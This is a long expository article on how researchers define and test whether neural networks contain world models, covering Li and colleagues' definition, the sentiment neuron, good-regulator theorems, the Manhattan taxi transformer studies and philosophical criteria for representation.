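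Other researchers judge by behavior and say that a system has a world model if its outputs are correct across a whole domain, for instance if every route it gives through a city follows streets that exist. Li and colleagues (2025) reject this view and define a world model as internal states that mirror the state of the world.

The same system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. The stored tic-tac-toe table behaves perfectly but has no internal states that mirror the board, as Li and colleagues require. They also point out that a network trained to predict the next state is a world model by the reinforcement-learning definition but does not necessarily contain one by theirs. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* similarly warns that video generators may produce realistic footage while losing track of things out of view. Its own definition, a compressed model of how the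 physical world changes, would exclude OthelloGPT because an Othello board represented by a list of moves is not a physical system.

In the recorded lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) suggests that being a model is a matter of degree, using models of the solar system as examples. Mitchell summarizes a version of this scale that begins with a lookup table in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*.

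| Grade | A question it answers | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Any question stored in it | Any other question |
| Map | How much farther from the sun is Saturn than Mercury? | Where will the planets be in three weeks? |
| Orrery (a mechanical model with a crank) | When will the planets next line up? | What if Earth and Mars swapped places? |
| Physical simulation | What if Earth and Mars swapped places? | Anything that depends on what its equations leave out |

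The grades also differ in how much work the user has to do. The user has to measure distances on a map or turn an orrery's crank, and a simulation takes a lot of setting up. Andreas places language models that are producing ordinary text somewhere between maps and orreries. On this view, a claim about a world model must specify which questions the model can be used to answer and how much further work the answers take. Mitchell adds that a map is useful only to someone who can read it, and that it is unclear what acts as the reader inside a network.

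### Every language model as a world model

At the other extreme is a definition that no language model can fail. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, fits language models into the reinforcement-learning definition by treating the text so far as the state and the choice of the next token as the action. If the state is "The cat" and the action is "sat", the next state is "The cat sat". With $V$ for the set of tokens and $V^*$ for all finite sequences of them,

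$$S = V^*, \qquad A = V, \qquad T(s,a) = s \cdot a$$

where the dot means adding a token to the end of the text. The network supplies the policy, which gives the probability of choosing each token.

The function $T$ is always right, but no network had to learn it. It is the same for a trained model, an untrained model and a program that picks tokens at random, and it contains no information about cats. Dubois acknowledges that the transition is trivial and that "all content is in the policy". *Agentic World Modeling* distinguishes a world model, which describes how states change under actions, from a planner, which chooses the actions. By that distinction, the trained part of Dubois's language model is the planner.

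Dubois argues that language models are one extreme of a range of designs, and that researchers can move along this range by degrees. Dubois does not propose a test for networks. The paper also cites the board state represented in OthelloGPT's activations as evidence of a richer model, but that is a claim about internal states, which the formal argument does not support.

### The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

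Li and colleagues want an internal-state definition that experiments can test. They illustrate it with an imaginary network that drives a robot vacuum cleaner. The world $W$ is the living room, with its furniture and dust. An observation function $\alpha$, here a camera, turns the state of the room into the network's input $X$, which the network turns into an output $Y$, the motor commands. Splitting the network at any layer gives a function $f_1$ that computes the activations $Z$ from the input and a function $f_2$ that computes the output from the activations.

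The model $M$ is a simplified version of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. Two functions lead to it, $\varphi_1$ from the world and a decoder $g$ from the activations:

$$\begin{array}{ccccc} X & \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} & Z & \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} & Y \\ {\scriptstyle \alpha}\,\big\uparrow & & \big\downarrow\,{\scriptstyle g} & & \\ W & \xrightarrow{\;\varphi_1\;} & M & & \end{array}$$

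The activations contain a world model if both routes from $W$ to $M$ give the same result for every state $w$ of the world:

$$\varphi_1(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

If the robot is two meters from one wall and three from another, a person with a tape measure gets (2, 3). Taking a picture, running it through the network's first layers and decoding the activations must also give (2, 3). Checking this doesn't require a complete mathematical description of the room or the camera.

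The requirement rules nothing out unless both functions into $M$ must be simple. If neither is restricted, one can choose any $g$ and define $\varphi_1$ as whatever the other route produces, so the routes agree by construction and every network models something. Restricting only $g$ does not help. If $g$ reads off a single neuron and $\varphi_1$ is "the value that this neuron would have if the camera photographed the room", the equation holds for every neuron in every network.

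Restricting only $\varphi_1$ fails because an unrestricted $g$ can compute the robot's position from any activations that preserve the picture. As Li and colleagues point out, its success would then mostly be a fact about the picture. A simple $\varphi_1$ ensures that $M$ is a recognizable aspect of the world, and a simple $g$ ensures that the network has done most of the computation needed to extract $M$.

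The observer has to specify both classes of simple functions in advance. For $g$, the class might be linear functions, single neurons or very small networks. For $\varphi_1$, standard mathematical classes are enough if the world is mathematical, for example if it consists of pairs of numbers to be added. For a living room, Li and colleagues suggest "human-interpretable" functions, which can be described in terms a person can reasonably understand. They admit that this class is vague.

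### Ruling out trivial models

Even if only simple functions are allowed, a network can satisfy the definition merely because its input already contains the model. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *learned* only if no comparably simple function computes it directly from the input.

One case Li and colleagues have in mind is a table of how often each word appears near each other word. Simple linear methods applied to these counts recover relations like the one between a country and its capital, along with some geography. If a network received the counts as input, finding the same relations in its activations would not show that it had learned them. Li and colleagues apply the same caution to Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 finding that linear probes could recover places and dates from language models. Marcus objects more strongly in *muddles about models*, arguing that people already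 knew one could infer geography from text, and that correlations are "no substitute for a map".

Fitting the same kind of decoder to word counts and to activations would settle part of this dispute. But a language model processes one text at a time, while the counts summarize a whole collection of texts, so they are never its input. Researchers would still have to decide whether the counts are the right comparison.

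Their other case is more surprising. Imagine a weight bobbing on a spring, with position $p$ and velocity $v$. A network sees only the position, at regular intervals of length $\Delta$, and learns to predict the next one. A linear probe then finds the velocity in its activations. It looks as if the network has discovered a hidden property of the world, but in units that make the weight's angular frequency 1,

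$$p(t-\Delta) = p(t)\cos\Delta - v(t)\sin\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v(t) = \frac{p(t)\cos\Delta - p(t-\Delta)}{\sin\Delta}$$

as long as $\sin\Delta$ is not zero. The velocity is a linear function of the last two inputs, so a linear probe on the input would have found it too.

Takens's theorem, published around 1980, shows how general this is. If the state of a smooth system consists of $n$ numbers, then under mild conditions $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity are enough to identify the full state. The theorem guarantees only that the readings are a smooth, reversible recoding of the state, and this recoding need not be linear. For a more complicated system than a spring, a linear decoder might fail to recover the state from the readings but succeed from the activations. The network would then have learned to put the state into linear form, and its model would pass the test.

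Comparing the input with the activations can also be unfair, because a linear function of 10,000 activations has far more adjustable numbers than a linear function of 100 inputs. Li and colleagues suggest checking whether the decoder also works when a random function replaces the trained layers. This check serves the same purpose as testing an untrained network.

A model can also be trivial because the task demands it. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative will have activations that reflect the difference. Li and colleagues call a model *emergent* only if no simple function recovers it from the output. In a network that adds two numbers, the sum is not an emergent model, since the output already gives it. Some other authors use "emergent" to mean that a model appears suddenly during training, but Li and colleagues do not.

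A model can meet all these conditions and still go unused, because the later layers may read only other activations. To exclude this case, Li and colleagues add a function $\varphi_2$ from the model to the output. The model is *causally complete* if it fixes the whole output:

$$\varphi_2(g(z)) = f_2(z)$$

The robot's position would fail if the motor commands also depended on the battery level. Li and colleagues think that complete models may exist in networks built for small mathematical tasks, but do not expect to find one in ChatGPT. For a model to be simply *causal*, it has to determine only some simplified aspect $A$ of the output, such as whether the robot turns left or right. With $k$ for the function that extracts this aspect, the requirement is

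$$\varphi_2(g(z)) = k(f_2(z))$$

The aspect also has to vary. Otherwise one could choose something that is always true of the output, which any model would predict.

Whether these equations hold can depend on which activations $z$ they cover. Suppose a layer has two activations, $a$ and $b$, and for every picture the camera can take, both are 1 if the robot is near a wall and both are 0 otherwise. The decoder reads $a$, and the later layers read only $b$. The equations hold for all these pictures, even though the network never uses $a$. They fail only for combinations such as $(a, b) = (1, 0)$, which no picture produces. Li and colleagues therefore recommend also testing activations that ordinary inputs don't produce, which requires intervening on the network. As with causal abstraction, the observer must then decide which unusual activations are a fair test.

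Finally, a *local* world model has to satisfy the equations for only some states of the world. Requiring them to hold everywhere would exclude nearly every model in a general-purpose system. Andreas describes an experiment with language models that read instructions for pouring colored liquids between beakers. A linear probe recovered the exact contents of about 76 percent of the beakers, compared with 63 percent for guessing that nothing changes. In text-based adventure games, it recovered the full state of 95 to 97 percent of objects. To count as local world models, the models need not track the beakers or objects when the text is about something else. But the observer should choose the subset of states before seeing the results, to avoid picking one that suits them.

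### The sentiment neuron

Li and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a result from an early language model. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favorable. On a standard set of film reviews, a cutoff on that unit's activation labeled 92.30 percent correctly. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88 percent, and the best method at the time reached 94.09 percent.

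| Part of the definition | In this case |
|---|---|
| World $W$ | The reviewers, their emotions and the circumstances in which they wrote |
| Observation $\alpha$ | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| Input $X$ | The text of a review |
| Activations $Z$ | The network's units |
| Output $Y$ | The next character |
| Model $M$ | The writer's sentiment |
| World to model, $\varphi_1$ | A person labels the sentiment |
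| Decoder $g$ | Reading one unit |
| Aspect of the output $A$ | Whether the generated text is favorable, as judged by a person |

Whether the model is learned depends on what counts as a simple function of the text. If the only simple functions read one character at a time, the model easily qualifies as learned. But in the same comparison, a linear classifier that used counts of short word sequences scored 91.87 percent, less than half a percentage point below the neuron. If functions of those counts are also simple, the input already contained most of the model in simple form. Even so, the network developed the neuron without the sentiment labels that the classifier needed.

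The model is emergent, because the probability of the next character does not reveal the writer's mood in any simple way. It is also causal, because fixing the unit at one value made the network write favorable text and fixing it at another made the text unfavorable. (Li and colleagues give the values as one and zero, whereas *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) gives them as +1 and −1.) This result does not quite fit the scheme, because the output in the diagram is a single character, but a person can judge sentiment only in a longer passage, which takes many runs of the network. The model is not causally complete, because knowing that a review is favorable does not determine its next character. And since the evidence comes from reviews, it supports only a local model.

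The neuron's exact role is less certain. The other 4,095 units could hold the same information about sentiment, so the small gap between 92.30 and 92.88 percent does not show that nearly all of it was in this one unit, as Radford and colleagues inferred. Testing that would require removing the neuron and measuring how well a classifier did with the rest. In 2019 Donnelly and Roegiest questioned the neuron's role in prediction, though Li and colleagues consider those results unclear. The steering experiment shows what happens when someone forces the unit to a value, but not how much the network relies on it in ordinary use. The definition would still be satisfied if several units carried the information, but it would be misleading to call this one "the" sentiment neuron.

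In this example, one person labels the reviews and another judges the generated text, but neither can see the writer's emotions. If the labeler and the network misread a sarcastic review in the same way, the result still counts as a success. Li and colleagues accept human labels as a practical way to make $\varphi_1$ measurable, and acknowledge that this part of the diagram may not be rigorous mathematics.

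The definition also needs a standard for how closely the two routes to $M$ must agree, because real networks almost never satisfy the equations exactly. Li and colleagues say that what counts as a good approximation depends on context. They accept results well above chance but far from perfect, such as those for the beakers, as evidence of a world model that explains part of a system's behavior, with cruder rules explaining the rest. Marcus sets a higher standard, so he could agree with them about a network's error rates and still disagree about whether it has a world model. He objects that the decoded geography puts dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean, a mistake that no competent person would make.

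### From successful behavior to an internal model

These choices might be avoidable. If an agent could not succeed without a model of its environment, its success would prove that it has one, and nobody would need to choose a decoder. The best-known argument of this kind concerns regulators, systems that keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates (must be isomorphic with it).

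In their setup, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome, and the best regulator is the one that minimizes the outcome's entropy. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so always giving one of the two responses would lower it. If both responses lead to the same outcome, using only one is simpler. The best regulator therefore always gives the same response to the same state.

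This is much weaker than the title suggests. Suppose a system has the states 0, 1 and 2, and the outcome is the remainder when the sum of the state and the response is divided by 3. A regulator can hold the outcome at 0 by responding to 0 with 0, to 1 with 2 and to 2 with 1, and its responses do mirror the states. But if the outcome depends only on the response, a regulator that always responds with 0 is just as successful. Because it also has a single fixed response to each state, it counts as a model of the system even though it ignores the system's state.

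Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that the theorem offers no evidence that internal models are necessary, because its definition of a model covers systems that do not use one. Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a good regulator need not reconstruct the system's variables internally, and proposes that limiting how much information it can carry forward (an information bottleneck) could force it to. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, instead prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates. They accept that the observer imposes this model from outside and that the model may be trivial.

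Later theorems have stronger premises and conclusions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a decision whose payoff depends on its environment, but the decision does not change the environment. They assume the agent still chooses well after a wide range of changes to the environment, if someone tells it what has changed. They prove that for almost all such tasks, an outsider can use the agent's choices alone to reconstruct the causal relations and probabilities relevant to the payoff. The reconstruction is slightly inaccurate if the choices are slightly worse than optimal.

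For example, suppose an agent gets one point for correctly guessing whether a patient is ill, and a share $p$ of patients are normally ill. We tell the agent that a treatment has cured a randomly chosen fraction $c$ of the ill patients, which leaves a share $(1-c)p$ of all patients ill. The best guess is "ill" as long as this share is above one half. If the agent switches to "healthy" when $c$ reaches 0.375, then $0.625\,p = 0.5$, so we can infer from its guesses alone that $p$ is 0.8.

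Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the argument to agents whose actions change the environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see the current one, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change. The agent receives goals made up of as many as $n$ steps, and on every such goal its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. For any action, let $P$ be the true probability that it leads from one given state to another. A fixed procedure can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

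$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit on the error is about 0.11 for goals of 50 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,000.

The procedure offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose that pushing a stuck door opens it with probability 0.7, and the agent can aim for either at most $r$ openings in ten attempts or more than $r$. Its chance of getting at most 6 is 35 percent, and its chance of getting at most 7 is 62 percent, so a perfect agent aims for more than $r$ when $r$ is 6 and for at most $r$ when $r$ is 7. Someone who sees this switch can infer that the probability is between about 0.64 and 0.74, and longer series of attempts narrow the range.

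Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no such model. It only has to know which action is best for each goal, which does not reveal the probabilities. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, their procedure recovered the environment fairly accurately even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can only partly see, and to less general agents.

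These theorems avoid the triviality of the 1970 result, because an agent that ignored its environment could not meet their conditions. But they apply to agents of any design, so they don't show what form an agent's model takes. The agent in the medical example might store only the number 0.375 and compare it with $c$. An outsider would have to calculate how common the illness is from that number. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a model, but they explicitly leave open whether the agent uses it for anything, such as planning.

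They add that the agent's activations must encode the model too, because the activations produce the policy. This is true only in a permissive sense of "encode", because their procedure calculates the probabilities from the whole record of the agent's choices across many goals. Li and colleagues require a simple decoder that finds the model in the activations themselves. Under the theorem, an enormous table that listed a good action for every goal and situation would contain a world model, whereas the tic-tac-toe table would not contain one by Li and colleagues' standard.

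The theorems can also miss a world model that a probe would find. An agent may predict the effects of its actions accurately but plan so badly that it fails at most of its goals. Such an agent violates the theorem's assumptions, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure might not recover its world model.

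## One network judged in two ways: the Manhattan taxi model

An agent with an accurate model of its environment can still fail at its goals. A network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan may be a mild example. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the behavior of this network and two related ones, and concluded that all three were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the same network and found an accurate map. They accept that the network makes the kinds of mistakes the first study reported, but disagree about the cause.

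### Training on directions alone

Vafa and colleagues started from public records of where taxi rides in Manhattan began and ended. They represented the streets as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street, each labeled with one of eight compass directions. Each training example consists of the starting intersection, the destination, the moves between them ("N, N, NE, E"), and an end marker. The network gets no coordinates and no list of which intersections are connected.

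Three separate networks were each trained on one kind of generated route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), or random walks. The random-walk network has 1.5 billion weights and trained on 91 million routes. It did best in most of the later tests, and it is the one about which the two studies reach such different conclusions.

All three networks look excellent on ordinary tests. Given a new start and destination, they produced a valid route 96 to 99 percent of the time, and their first choice for the next move was almost always legal. A linear probe on the last layer of the random-walk network identified the taxi's current intersection 99 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for an untrained network.

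### The evidence against a coherent map

Vafa and colleagues define success by the sequences a network can produce. Let $s$ be the text so far and $q(s)$ the state it leads to, which here means the current intersection and the destination. The network recovers the map if, for every valid $s$,

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q(s))$$

where $L^W$ is the set of legal continuations and $L^m$ is the set of continuations in which the network gives every token more than some small probability, which they set at 0.01. They prove that a network meets this definition exactly when it allows the right set of next tokens at every point.

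However, a network that predicts the next token almost perfectly may still be far from meeting the definition. The paper's example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh, regardless of earlier moves, makes only legal predictions until some column fills up. It therefore does well on more than 99 percent of states, even though it contains no information about the board.

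They therefore compare longer continuations. In the compression test, they take two routes of equal length that reach the same intersection with the same destination. They sample 30 complete continuations after the first route and check that each token also has a probability above 0.01 after the second. The pair fails if any token falls short. The random-walk network scored 50 percent, although it scored 100 percent when the continuations were only one move long. It did almost perfectly on the reverse test, which measures whether a network distinguishes different states.

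The compression test is very strict. If the continuations are 80 moves long, it covers 2,400 moves. If each move independently has a chance $q$ of falling below the threshold, a pair passes with probability $(1-q)^{2400}$, which is one half when $q$ is about 0.0003. About one disagreement per 3,500 moves would therefore be enough to produce the network's score.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the network's routes implied. They sampled routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, many of them farther apart than the pairs in training. A program then connected the real intersections to make these routes possible, using real streets where it could and otherwise adding whichever false street let the route continue longest. On the resulting map, some streets labeled northwest ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. When the researchers instead added random errors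 to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan. They therefore ruled out the possibility that the network had the right map and only made a few mistakes in writing out routes.

However, this control changes only one direction in an otherwise correct route, so it doesn't cover consecutive errors. Someone with a perfect map who is mistaken about where they are may give several directions in a row that would be right for where they think they are.

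The detour test matters more in practice. While a network was producing a route, the researchers replaced some of its moves with the legal move it ranked lowest. The shortest-path network completed 99 percent of its routes without detours, but only 6 percent when they replaced one move in ten. The random-walk network completed 93 percent when they replaced half its moves, and 51 percent when they replaced three quarters. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reported that detours made all the navigation models fail, which overstates the random-walk network's results.

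Researchers still use these measures. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), for example, uses them to evaluate new training methods. It finds that training a network to predict several tokens at once raises its compression score but slightly lowers one of its scores for telling states apart.

### The map in the activations

Beckmann and colleagues looked for a representation of each intersection in the random-walk network's activations. For each intersection, they averaged a layer's activations over many moments when the taxi was there, then subtracted the average for all intersections. This gave a direction for each of 4,516 intersections. To decode the taxi's position, they checked which intersection's average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method identified 99.6 percent of intersections with at least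 90 percent accuracy.

That result adds little to the 99 percent that Vafa and colleagues had already reported for their probe. The new evidence is about the streets. Beckmann and colleagues applied the network's final output step to the average activations for each intersection and counted any move with a probability above 1 percent as legal. This recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4 percent of intersections.

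A list of legal moves does not include where each one leads, so they ran two more tests. In one, they inserted an intersection's direction into the activations, gave the network a move such as "N", and recorded which intersection's direction then grew the most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6 percent of the 8,934 streets they tested. In the other, they trained one linear probe for each compass direction to predict where the taxi would end up if it moved that way, including moves it did not make. The probes were right 89.2 percent of the time at intersections left out of their training. Leaving some out is essential because the street map is the same on every ride, and a probe trained on every intersection could memorize the map even if the network had not learned it.

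They also tested whether the network uses the encoded position. They chose two intersections, each one move from the same destination but on different sides of it. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted the direction encoding that intersection from the activations and added the one encoding the second. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network then made the move that reaches the destination from the second intersection. It never made that move without the edit, and made it in 8 percent of cases when the researchers used the directions of random intersections.

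A separate signal, called the goal compass, encodes the bearing from the taxi to its destination. Setting it to a chosen bearing made the taxi travel that way over the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18 degrees. When the signal was removed, more than 99 percent of moves remained legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 percent. The network therefore uses different information to stay on the streets and to head for its destination.

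### How the network loses its place

The 4,516 intersection directions lie in a space of 1,600 activations, and 90 percent of the variation among them is in 244 dimensions. They can't all be perpendicular, so they overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbor averages 48 degrees.

The overlap makes it easier to mistake one intersection for another. Suppose the activations contain the correct intersection's direction with strength $a$, plus some noise perpendicular to it. A wrong intersection whose direction lies at an angle $\theta$ to the correct one already gets a reading of $a\cos\theta$, so it comes out ahead if the noise adds more than

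$$a(1-\cos\theta)$$

At 48 degrees, $\cos\theta$ is about 0.67, so the noise has to add about 100 if $a$ is 300, but only about 50 if $a$ is 150.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the position signal weakens under conditions that were rare in training. The network learned from random walks, so its routes wander. The start and destination pairs used to draw the map were also typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go made up 0.1 percent of positions on ordinary rides and 5.4 percent on the map-drawing routes, where they produced 57 percent of the illegal moves in the researchers' own run of the test. Repeated detours lead to similar situations by forcing the taxi away from its destination.

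Many of the network's mistakes about its position do no harm, because it tends to encode intersections with the same legal moves in similar directions. If it confuses two of these intersections, it will often choose a move that is legal at both, and it can then correct its position using the positions it encoded at earlier moves.

The network made an illegal move on 8.5 percent of the map-drawing routes and 25.6 percent of the detour rides. To test their explanation, the researchers added the direction of the taxi's true intersection to the activations after every move.

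| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Map-drawing routes with only legal moves | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that reached the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The repair removed about two thirds of the failures in the map-drawing test but only about a quarter in the detour test, so a weak position signal explains the strange map better than it explains the trouble with detours. Overlap between intersections also accounts for only some of the failures. In 29 percent of the illegal moves on map-drawing routes, the signal had become so weak that the leading wrong intersection hardly resembled the right one. Beckmann and colleagues treat these cases as a breakdown beyond superposition. Such cases made up 49 percent of the illegal moves in the detour test.

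The researchers give a similar account of the compression test. In 146 pairs of routes, the activations at the end of both routes always identified the correct intersection, even in the 94 pairs that failed. The failures came later, during the continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination, the score fell from 0.983 for destinations up to 4 moves away to 0.167 for those more than 60 moves away. A low score therefore does not show that the network failed to recognize that the two routes led to the same place.

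### Comparing the networks

Beckmann and colleagues then applied their measures to other networks, including two smaller ones from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025). The last network in the table also learned to predict its own next activations.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Random walks, large | Random walks, small | Random walks, small, predicts activations |
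|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Exact set of legal moves | 18.1% | 99.4% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| Next intersection, by probe | 23.5% | 89.2% | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Error when following the compass | 25.8° | 18.1° | 17.3° | 17.6° |
| Detour rides completed | 0.0% | 63.1% | 77.5% | 78.5% |

The training routes made the biggest difference. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on small grids. A network trained on random walks had built a position code by its eighth layer and no longer needed the earlier directions after that, whereas networks trained to find shortest paths depended on those directions in every layer. Training on shortest paths may put too little pressure on a network to learn about streets that efficient routes avoid.

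The small networks handled detours better than the large one, although their maps were not clearly better. They lost track of the taxi's position less often, perhaps because they were trained on the data six times and the large network only once.

The 12.7 percent figure for the shortest-path network depends heavily on the decoder. In a separate experiment, Beckmann and colleagues found that comparing activations with averages identified the taxi's position 53.9 percent of the time, while a trained linear probe reached 92.3 percent. Both decoders are linear, so this network encodes the position well by the usual standard, which is that some linear decoder succeeds. But edits based on the probe's directions changed the network's moves less often than edits based on the averages, so the more accurate decoder did not better identify what the network uses.

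Some of the other measures are less trustworthy than they first appeared. As a small network trained from step 30,000 to step 300,000, the probe for next intersections improved from 72 to 83 percent. Over the same period, on the test that inserts an intersection and a move, the share of cases with the correct answer among the top five fell from 59 to 32 percent. The researchers prefer the probe and suspect that the insertion test puts the network in too artificial a situation. The compression test can make a poor network look better than it is. At step 200 the network scored 0.404 on it while keeping to the streets on only 1.8 percent of rides, because the network can produce the same wrong continuations for two routes.

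### Applying the definitions

The large random-walk network has a world model by some definitions and not by others.

| What the definition requires | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next moves on ordinary rides | Yes | Nearly all are legal |
| Exactly the legal continuations | No | Illegal moves; compression score of about 0.5 |
| A simple decoder that recovers the state of the world | Yes, on ordinary rides | Position decoded 99% of the time, against 10% without training |
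| A state that affects the output | Yes | Edits to the position change the next move |
| A state that fixes the whole output | No | Other signals also affect the moves |
| Predicting the results of actions | Mostly | Next intersection recovered for 89% of moves |

The network qualifies most clearly under the definition by Li and colleagues. Their model $M$ would be the taxi's current intersection, which a person could find by following the moves on a map. It counts as learned because the same kind of decoder fails on an untrained network. It counts as emergent because the next-move probabilities do not identify one intersection among thousands in any simple way. It is causal but not causally complete. For instance, Beckmann and colleagues found a direction that controls how much the taxi wanders, and adjusting it cut the average successful route from 3.7 to 1.3 times the shortest possible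 length.

Strictly speaking, this is a model of the taxi's location, not of Manhattan. The definition concerns states of the world that vary, and the street map never varies, so a decoder could output it correctly without using the activations. The evidence about streets fits better with the stronger definitions that require a network to predict the effects of actions.

Mitchell's requirement that a world model be abstract is harder to apply. The network has a separate direction for each intersection, and nothing suggests these would be useful in another city. But an accurate street map is also mostly a list of particular intersections and connections, so it is unclear what a more abstract model of Manhattan would contain.

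### Having a map and using it

One might object that a network whose map fails under detours doesn't fully have the map. We would doubt that a taxi driver knew Manhattan if they got lost whenever a closed road forced a long diversion, because finding unfamiliar routes is a large part of what a map is for. The researchers' method of finding the map gives this objection some support. They averaged over many rides, which removes most of the noise, but the network has only the noisy activations on any one ride. The repair also relied on someone outside the network who knew the taxi's true position at every move.

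The repair is still the best reply to the objection. It supplied the taxi's position, and the network's later layers turned that position into legal moves, so they must have retained largely correct information about the streets. A driver lost in fog can likewise take wrong turns while remembering how the streets connect. So it is a mistake to infer from the strange reconstructed map that the network had learned strange streets. Vafa and colleagues are still right that the network fails their definition, and anyone who wants directions from it has good reason to care, whatever the cause.

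Beckmann and colleagues propose studying a network's "world modeling" instead of asking whether it has a world model. That means finding out which parts of the environment's structure the network has learned, which mechanisms use them to guide behavior, and when those mechanisms work together reliably. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) had similarly proposed studying understanding by asking what kinds of mechanism handle a given task within a model.

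Judging each ability separately shows that the shortest-path network has a working goal compass but a poor model of which moves are legal. A single verdict would hide this difference. The abilities also develop at different times, so the small random-walk network did not acquire a map at any one moment. After 3,000 of its 300,000 training steps, it encoded the exact set of legal moves for 98 percent of intersections, but only 22 percent of intersections could be decoded with at least 90 percent accuracy.

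The proposal replaces one disputed question with several that experiments can address, but answering each one still requires a decoder, a set of test rides and a passing mark. It was also easier to carry out for the taxi model than it usually will be, because the taxi's world has a finite number of states, each move has only one possible result, and the researchers had the true map for comparison. For a language model that has read about a real city, nobody has a complete list of states, so researchers would first have to decide what structure to look for.

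## When an internal state stands for something

When the taxi model makes an illegal move, its activations often resemble the pattern for an intersection other than the one the taxi is at. The tests described so far do not justify calling the network wrong about the taxi's position. A probe can show that activations correlate with a property, and an intervention can show that the output depends on those activations, but a state can pass both tests even if there is no value it should have had. Many philosophers hold that a state represents something only if it could also misrepresent it. If so, a network can carry information about a target and use that information without representing the target.

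Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, explains why information is not enough. On Dretske's definition, a signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ when

$$\Pr(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

where $k$ is whatever the receiver already knows. A gas gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if its reading makes this certain. It follows that nothing can carry the information that $s$ is $F$ unless $s$ really is $F$. False information is no more a kind of information, Dretske writes, than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

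The mutual information that probes estimate is less strict, because it is averaged over many inputs and so allows exceptions. But an exception to a correlation is not in itself a mistake. For example, smoke without fire weakens the correlation between the two, but we wouldn't call the smoke wrong.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes the philosophers' demand testable. A layer's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the activations could in principle misrepresent the property on some input. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

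In one of Harding's examples, BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. To test the first criterion, the researcher trains probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations. To test the second, the researcher changes the activations so that these probes become less certain, while the results of probes for other properties stay nearly the same. The output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, if a model completes "the man with the children" with "is" 99 percent of the time, removing information about singular and plural should push it toward an even split between "is" and "are". A switch from "is" to "was" would suggest that the researcher had disturbed something else.

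The third test runs in the other direction. The researcher looks for a change $a$ to the activations that moves the probes closer to the truth:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,g(a(h(x)))\big) < D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,g(h(x))\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ gives the true label a probability of 1, and the inequality must hold for every accurate probe $g$ that plausibly reads the activations as the later layers do. If a probe gave "noun" a probability of 0.2 before the change and 0.9 after, the divergence would fall from 2.3 bits to 0.15. If BERT also becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the original activations misrepresented "waltzes".

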